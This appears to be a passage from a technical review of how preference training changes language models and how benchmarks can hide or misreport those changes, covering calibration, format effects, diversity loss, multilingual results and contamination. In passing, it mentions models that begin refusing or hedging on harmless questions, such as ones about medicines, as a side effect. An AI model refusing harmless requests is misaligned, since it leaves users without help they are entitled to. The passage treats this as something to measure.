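The same words can begin a test question, a chat message or a web page, and a model's response depends on which of these the prompt most resembles. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan apply this idea to forgetting in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Harmon and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about its task but does not erase its abilities.

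A simple formula shows how this could lower a score. Let $t$ stand for a task that the model might treat the prompt $x$ as setting. The chance of a credited answer is then

$$P(\text{credit}\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(\text{credit}\mid x,t)$$

Suppose a model treats 90% of the prompts in a reading test as short-answer exercises and 10% as requests for conversation. The scorer marks 80% of its short answers and 20% of its conversational answers correct, for a total of 74%. If preference training changes the split to 40% and 60%, the score falls to 44%, even though the model reads as well as before. Worked examples that restored the original split would recover all 30 points.

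If training changed how a model answers rather than what it can understand, a prompt that makes the intended task clearer should recover at least part of the loss. InstructGPT's SFT model fit this pattern on DROP. The PPO model fits less well, since it remained well behind the SFT model on all three passage tests even with worked examples. Either the examples were not enough to override the way of answering it had learned, or its ability to understand text had declined.

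### Confidence after preference training

A model can keep choosing the right option while its probabilities become less informative. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give as

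$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right. It gives another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 55% of those right. Its error is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$, or 11 percentage points.

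Calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and it can be low even when a model's confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

GPT-4 is the best-known example of calibration getting worse while accuracy stayed about the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU. Confidence closely matched accuracy in the pretrained model but matched it significantly less well after post-training, even though the average exam score barely changed.

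*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of 14 to 20 percentage points for four open models trained with RLHF or DPO. The questions came from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical exam set.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error as released | Error after temperature scaling | Error after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 62.3 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
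| Vicuna 7B | 43.4 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1 | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. If the options have probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, a constant of 2 lowers the first to about 64% and keeps the order the same, so accuracy doesn't change. This adjustment alone removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error, so much of the overconfidence could be corrected without changing which answer the model ranked first. Further fine-tuning on similar questions removed more of the error and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

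Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, training may push nearly all of the probability onto the preferred response. They argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

Their figures don't show how common the problem is, because they chose poorly calibrated models. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well in their tests. They also rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 100%, so the measure doesn't reflect how likely the model was to begin its answer with one of those letters.

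The experiment by van Niekerk and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, because they measured the same models before and after extra RLHF. The Gemma model's accuracy on MultiArith, which contains simpler arithmetic problems, fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%, while its calibration error rose from 7.4 to 12.7 points. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell by 3.1 points and its calibration error rose from 12.2 to 17.8 points. Calibration can therefore worsen with or without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

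It is less clear which stage of training causes the harm. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence because it fits the model's probabilities to the data, whereas PPO and DPO encourage overconfidence in whatever earns reward. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT reduced the calibration error from 16.3 to 3.4 points, while DPO made confidence less reliable. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that instruction tuning, which is usually a form of SFT, also harms calibration. The training data could explain the disagreement, since imitating correct answers to test questions differs from imitating long chat responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also say that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it. The prompt's layout can therefore change the confidence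 a test measures.

A model can be poorly calibrated without knowing less, and its probabilities can still be useful. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found no correlation between calibration error and accuracy across 15 chat models. All were miscalibrated, but in the models that did well on the questions, wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. A developer could therefore still use the probabilities to decide which answers to check, although they would overstate how often the model is right. Few developers publish the calibration results that users would need for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

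### When a higher score hides a loss

Changes in answering style can also raise a score. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and puts a share $f$ of those answers in a form that the scorer accepts. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is

$$S=K\times f$$

Suppose that before preference training $K$ is 70% and $f$ is 80%, which gives a score of 56%. After training, $K$ falls to 65%, but the model follows the format almost perfectly and $f$ rises to 98%. The score is then 63.7%, so a before-and-after check shows a gain of almost eight points even though the model can answer fewer questions. If worked examples raised $f$ to 98% for both versions, the scores would be 68.6% before training and 63.7% after, and the check would show a loss of 4.9 points.

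Pretrained models are the most likely to start with a low $f$, so comparisons with them carry the greatest risk of this error. Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement they saw after reasoning training came from better instruction following. Programming tests at Anthropic support a similar conclusion. RLHF modestly improved the scores of its largest code model, but Bai and colleagues got slightly better scores from the model without RLHF by putting a couple of code examples in the prompt. RLHF may therefore have raised the scores without adding any programming skill, and the gain could easily have hidden a real loss of a point or two.

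### Telling the cases apart

A team that has the starting checkpoint and the trained model can narrow down the cause of a change in four steps:

1. Score both versions by likelihood and by their written answers.
2. Repeat the test with several prompts, including versions with and without the chat template.
3. Add worked examples, taken from questions outside the test, and see how much of the difference remains.
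4. Read the responses to items that one version got right and the other got wrong.

Both versions need to be tested in the same way. If the team tries ten prompts on the trained model and compares the best result with a single run of the starting checkpoint, it will tend to underestimate the loss. Bai and colleagues avoided a similar bias in their programming tests. They expected RLHF to make the results sensitive to the sampling settings, so they tried ten combinations of settings on both versions of their largest model and compared the best result for each.

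The examples also need care, because a model may repeat their answers. When Wang and colleagues included a dummy example whose answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter was C on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt had an instruction to start with a letter and no example. Several real examples with varied answers make this repetition less likely.

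The table gives the most likely explanation for some common results.

| Result after preference training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Written score falls, likelihood score holds | Longer answers, hedging or refusals |
| Likelihood score falls, written score holds | A new way of opening responses |
| Both fall, but worked examples restore them | A different reading of the prompt |
| Both fall under every prompt, and readers confirm the errors | Lost ability |
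| Score rises, but the gain disappears or reverses with worked examples | Better format-following, perhaps hiding a loss |

None of these patterns is conclusive. A model might still recognise the right option in a list but no longer be able to produce it, in which case the first row would describe a real loss. One fair prompt that restores the score is good evidence that the ability survived, but if ten prompts fail, the team may simply not have found the right one. Worked examples could also teach the model part of the skill, though a handful are unlikely to teach it to understand text.

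Reading the responses can settle many of these doubts. If readers check 100 randomly chosen lost items and find the right answer in 60 of the new responses, the scorer caused roughly 60% of the recorded forgetting, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The annotators who worked with Molfese and colleagues also recorded why a response had no valid answer. In some responses, the reasoning supported one option and the last line named another, or the letter did not match the text beside it. In others, the model refused to answer, ignored the question or ran past the length limit. A high share of refusals would point to safety training, while contradictions between the reasoning and the final letter would be harder to dismiss as style. The readers should not know which version of the model wrote each response, and they should also check some responses that the scorer marked correct.

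When a model refuses or hedges heavily, it usually makes little difference to users whether it has lost an ability or only changed how it answers. A person who gets no answer to a question about a passage isn't helped by the fact that another prompt would have worked. The distinction matters more for changes in format, because a person can easily understand a response that ends "the most probable answer may be C", even if a scorer's text pattern misses it. But many users now pass a model's output to other software, which may be just as strict as a test's scorer, and an answer that software can't read is a failure for them too.

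The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. It also matters to anyone who takes a low score as proof that a model cannot do something, because the model may be able to do it when a user words the request differently. Developers could meet both needs by publishing two scores for each version, one under their product's prompt and one under the best prompt they found.

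## Losses the usual benchmarks miss

A fair comparison of a model before and after preference training can still miss damage, because a benchmark detects losses only in the skills its questions require. The best evidence comes from studies that give the same trained model several kinds of test.

### One model, three tasks

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 preference pairs, most of them about financial reports that companies file with US regulators. The training method was DPO with two changes. It averages log probabilities over the tokens of each response, as SimPO does, and it adds an SFT term to keep the preferred response probable:

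$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{0.5}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad m=0.5\left[\frac{g(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{g(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

As in ordinary DPO, $g(y)$ compares a response's current log probability with its log probability under the reference model.

Each of the three tasks had 160 test questions. For extraction, the model reads a short passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section of the report and the filing date. For tool calls, it turns a request into a command written in JSON, a structured data format. For routing, it reads a question and replies with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE or OUT_OF_SCOPE. Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the change in points.

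| Task | Before | After | Average change | Range over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| Tool calls in JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Testing only extraction would have found no harm. The extraction result would even have passed a proper equivalence test, because it fell well inside the five-point margin that Yuan had set before running six of the eight seeds. The tool-call result would have narrowly failed, since one of its two confidence intervals reached −5.31. The ranges also show that a single training run is weak evidence. One run could have shown a small loss or a small gain on extraction, and a routing loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

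Most of the routing loss came from the model choosing valid but incorrect labels. At the end of training, 25.8% of its answers were errors of this kind. Another 10.6% were not valid labels, including some invented in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Before training, the total error rate was 6.25%, so incorrect choices among valid labels account for at least 19 of the 30 points lost. The model had become worse at telling what kind of question it was reading, or at matching it to the right label.

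### Why routing suffered most

Yuan hypothesizes that preference training does more harm to tasks whose answer format differs from the style favored in the preference data. In 378 of the 549 pairs, the preferred response is a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one is a shortened version without the numbers and dates. Routing calls for a bare label, which is very different from that style, and no pair covered routing. The other 171 pairs taught the model to choose the right tool, which may have partly protected the tool-call task. However, extraction also has short answers and had no pairs of its own, yet its performance held up. Yuan therefore says that three tasks are too few to settle the hypothesis.

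The model's training history suggests another explanation. The earlier SFT stage included routing labels and tool calls but nothing in the extraction format. Preference training then adjusted the same small set of added weights, about 0.03% of the total. Routing may have been a recently learned skill that the preference data did not reinforce, while extraction may have relied mostly on older weights that preference training did not change. This would fit all three results, but so would several other explanations. Training on a few routing examples alongside the preference pairs would help distinguish them.

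The SFT term did not prevent the damage. It kept the preferred responses about as probable as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin $m$ came from rejected responses becoming less probable. In the SimPO experiments, a similar term reduced the loss on arithmetic. Yuan did not run a version without the SFT term, so the term might have kept the routing loss from being worse.

The study covers one small model, artificial preference pairs and a light form of training. It shows that preference training can badly damage performance on one task and leave performance on a related one intact, but it doesn't show how often this happens in larger models.

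### What a near-perfect score can show

All three tasks were easy for the model at the start, but the routing test still showed the damage. When scores start near 100%, they have plenty of room to fall, so a test can detect severe harm, but it is much less sensitive to a moderate decline.

A benchmark of easy questions can miss a moderate loss of ability. In a simple model from educational testing, the probability of a correct answer is $\sigma(a-d)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a$ is the test-taker's ability and $d$ is the question's difficulty. Suppose training lowers $a$ by 0.5. On an easy question, with $a-d=4$ before training, the probability of a correct answer falls from 98.2% to 97.1%, which means fewer than two extra errors on average in a test of 160 such questions. On a hard question, with $a-d=0$, it falls from 50% to 37.8%. The easy test would clearly reveal a much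 larger loss, since lowering $a$ by 4 would reduce its expected score to 50%.

This formula treats ability as a single quantity, which Yuan's results contradict. The point about sensitivity still holds within one skill. If a model still scores 97% on picking dates out of short passages, that is no evidence about whether it can still reconcile two conflicting accounts in a difficult passage.

A model can also score high and still be inconsistent. One model that scores 97% when it answers every question once might always get the same 97% of questions right. Another with the same score could have a 97% chance of success on every question, so it would get a given question right four times in a row with probability $0.97^4$, or about 89%. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures this difference on elementary tasks by comparing how often a model gets a question right at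 least once in four tries with how often it gets it right all four times. The benchmark makes the same comparison across variants of each question. The researchers note that leading models can still fail at tasks people consider simple, and that few benchmarks measure consistency.

That benchmark compares finished models, so it does not show whether preference training helps or harms consistency. Two checkpoints with equal scores on a single try may not be equally consistent. A team can test for a difference by asking the model each question several times, with slightly different wording, before and after preference training.

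### Less varied responses

Later training often makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. This can help when a question has one right answer, but it may be a loss for stories, advice or brainstorming. A test that accepts only one answer per question cannot detect that loss.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality and variety of a model's summaries. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They tested it on Reddit posts and on news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than a reference summary, and the RLHF model won more often than the SFT model on both kinds of text.

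RLHF's advantage over SFT on news may depend on the judge. In a check with 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on that result.

To measure variety, the team generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They compared how many different word sequences the summaries contained, how far apart they were in meaning, and how often one contradicted another. RLHF greatly reduced variety on the first two measures and made no meaningful difference on the third. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Increasing the KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the SFT version, reduced variety further and generally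 lowered quality too. In a separate comparison on general instructions, the team found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

The loss of variety is at least partly avoidable. The modified method in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) produced more varied summaries of Reddit posts than standard PPO, by 18.3% on average for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 14.4% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

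More recently, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the effect of the preference step separately from that of the stages around it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they tested the released 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, again with 16 responses to each prompt. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

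| Olmo 3 model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Conversational | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed far more variety from the conversational model than from the reasoning model. One reason is that the reasoning model had already lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models. But DPO also removed a larger share of the variety that remained after SFT, 37% for the conversational model compared with about 11% for the reasoning model. The two models were trained on different preference data, so SFT may not explain the whole gap. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of their variety on average.

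Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, the pretrained model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished reasoning model on 93%. But when each had 16 attempts, both found the right answer at least once on 94% to 97% of the problems. Training had made the model much more reliable without greatly widening the range of problems it could solve in 16 attempts. When Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

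Reduced variety makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most common one. This method raised the pretrained model's GSM8K score by 24 points but the reasoning model's by only 0.4, because the reasoning model's 16 answers were nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for every model; more samples don't help when a model keeps repeating the same misconception.

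### Taking another point of view

A model may also become worse at presenting a view that its training did not favour. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models on everyday decisions in which two reasonable values conflict, such as personal freedom and loyalty to a group. The training always favoured the same side. They used SFT on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

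As training continued, the models chose the favoured side more often by default, as intended, but became worse at answering from the other side when prompted to. The team then gave the models a description of one value and asked which of two actions expressed it. The models' performance on this question, which is close to an ordinary inference question, fell at nearly the same rate.

Despite that fall, the models probably still had much of their understanding, but ordinary prompts no longer brought it out. They had trained only on two-option questions where one side was always right, so they may have learned to pick that side regardless of the question. Two other results support this explanation. Some checkpoints could still write arguments for the opposing view after they had stopped choosing it from a list. And when Dierking and colleagues gave the Llama model a little training on the recognition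 questions, its scores on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%.

The training was deliberately one-sided, while real preference data mixes many goals. Even so, the six leaderboard tasks would probably not detect the kind of loss seen in this experiment, because none of them requires a model to answer from a stated point of view.

### Other languages and dialects

Most of the tests and most of the preference training in this literature are in English. *CroCo* (2026), which covers seven European languages, describes preference training outside English as "comparatively underexplored".

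Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared models' reading comprehension in nine languages before and after training. They tested four chat models with 7 billion parameters, and the pretrained models they were built from, on two reading tests that supply a passage. Belebele is multiple choice, and the team scored it by the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. TyDiQA requires the model to write out an answer taken from a paragraph.

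On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, no model's score fell significantly in any language, and most scores rose. On TyDiQA, however, Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, fell significantly in six of the nine languages. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%. A team that ran only Belebele would have concluded that reading was unharmed in every language. InstructGPT's results in English had shown a similar split.

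The preference step may not have caused these losses. They are measured against the pretrained models, and the SFT version of Zephyr, trained on data that was 99.9% English, had already declined in most languages. Tülu 2, whose SFT data was about 13% non-English by accident, improved in most languages. It still declined in Bengali, which made up 71 of its about 1.3 million SFT examples.

An average over English speakers can hide a similar problem. Ryan and colleagues had models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and name the secret word. Pretrained Mistral got about 8% right whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The SFT stage that led to Zephyr raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerian players and 15.2 for Indian players. All three groups gained, but SFT opened a gap of about 14 points between American and Indian players. The preference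 step changed these scores far less.

Passage length and subject matter also limit what the usual tests can detect. SQuADv2 and TyDiQA use single paragraphs, so a steady score on them does not show that a model can still follow a long contract. ARC consists of school science questions, which give a model little reason to refuse, so a model could keep its ARC score and still begin refusing harmless questions about medicines. To detect these changes, a team would have to test the model on long documents and harmless but sensitive requests before and after preference training.

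### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have found their way into a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, and its score may hold steady while the underlying skill declines. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly before preference training, and none of the questions are in its training data. The preference data then happens to include a quarter of the test, and the model memorises those answers. Meanwhile its accuracy on questions it has not seen falls to 60%. The new score is

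$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.60=0.70$$

The before-and-after check shows no change, although the model has lost ten points on everything except the questions it memorised.

Contamination has a milder effect if the questions were already in the pretraining data. The versions of the model before and after preference training have both memorized the same answers, so the measured loss is smaller than the real one but does not disappear. Holding tests back during development, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, does not solve the problem by itself, because a test that no developer looks at can still be in the training data.

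There is clearer direct evidence that training data overlaps with test sets than that the overlap affects scores. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's later training data for long word sequences that also appear in their 15 test sets. The overlap was 2% or less for nine of the sets and between 7% and 30% for the other six, which include IFEval, two sets of mathematics problems and HumanEval, a common programming test. Their findings about variety were similar for both groups, but they did not set out to test whether overlap had raised accuracy.

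Yuan found none of the test prompts word for word in the training data, but at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concerned a company and report section that also appeared in the preference data. Yuan suggests that this familiarity may partly explain why the model could still do extraction after preference training. The tool-call results weaken that explanation a little, because 35 of the 45 lost answers across all eight runs gave the wrong stock symbol, even though at least 131 of the task's questions shared a company with the preference data.

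A more direct test would be to split a benchmark's questions by whether they overlap with the training data, then compare the drop in accuracy between the two groups. If accuracy held on the overlapping questions but fell on the others, memorization would be the likely reason the overall score stayed steady.

### Do benchmarks predict which model people prefer?

Developers also use benchmark scores as a sign of how useful a model is. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this with results from Hugging Face's second, harder leaderboard, which covers 4,576 models. An ordinary benchmark average gives every question the same weight. They instead learned a weight $w_m$ for each question and gave model $i$ the score

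$$s_i=\sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is the model's result on question $m$. Training adjusted the weights until models that ranked higher in preference also tended to have higher scores. The team then applied the weights to models that had played no part in the training.

The table shows rank correlations for models with at least 70 billion parameters. A value of 1 means the benchmark and the preferences put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

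| Preference | Reward model | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness | GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty | ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty | DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the benchmarks barely predicted which large model would rank higher for helpfulness, probably in part because the largest models are closer in ability. When the team included every model with at least 30 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

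Reward models, not users, supplied the preferences behind these rankings by scoring each model's responses to the IFEval prompts. The choice of reward model made a large difference. For helpfulness, the learned weights reached 0.71 with one reward model but only 0.33 with the other, barely beating the best single task in the second case. If a reward model favours long or polite answers, the weights will favour whichever questions happen to correlate with length or politeness.

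The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Gutierrez and colleagues used existing techniques for shortening benchmarks to cut the questions to 1,500 with little loss of accuracy. As few as 20 models could be enough, but only if someone already knew which 20 to choose.

Reweighting benchmarks to agree with preferences could help a customer choose between finished models, but it would be a poor way to look for side effects of preference training. A check for side effects has to measure something that the reward does not. Preference training raises the same kind of score as the reweighted benchmark, so that score could rise while the model's understanding of text got worse.

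### A cheap alarm

That independence is one of the better arguments for keeping the usual benchmarks. They also take little compute and catch serious damage, such as the collapse in arithmetic after training with one of the methods in the SimPO comparison. A team comparing dozens of training runs can use them to discard the worst before running slower tests.

A large fall in a benchmark score is a good reason to investigate, but a steady score is reassuring only about tasks that resemble the test. Yuan's model would have shown a large fall on a benchmark that included routing, but not on one that relied on extraction. Adding a few hundred questions based on the work a product's users do would therefore often be more useful than adding another general exam.

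Because the test takes few resources, a team can also run it throughout training instead of only at the end. In seven of Yuan's eight runs, routing accuracy was lowest partway through and then partly recovered. The tool-call score in one run fell to 76.9% midway and finished at 93.8%. A developer who stopped that run midway would have had a much worse model than the final score suggests.
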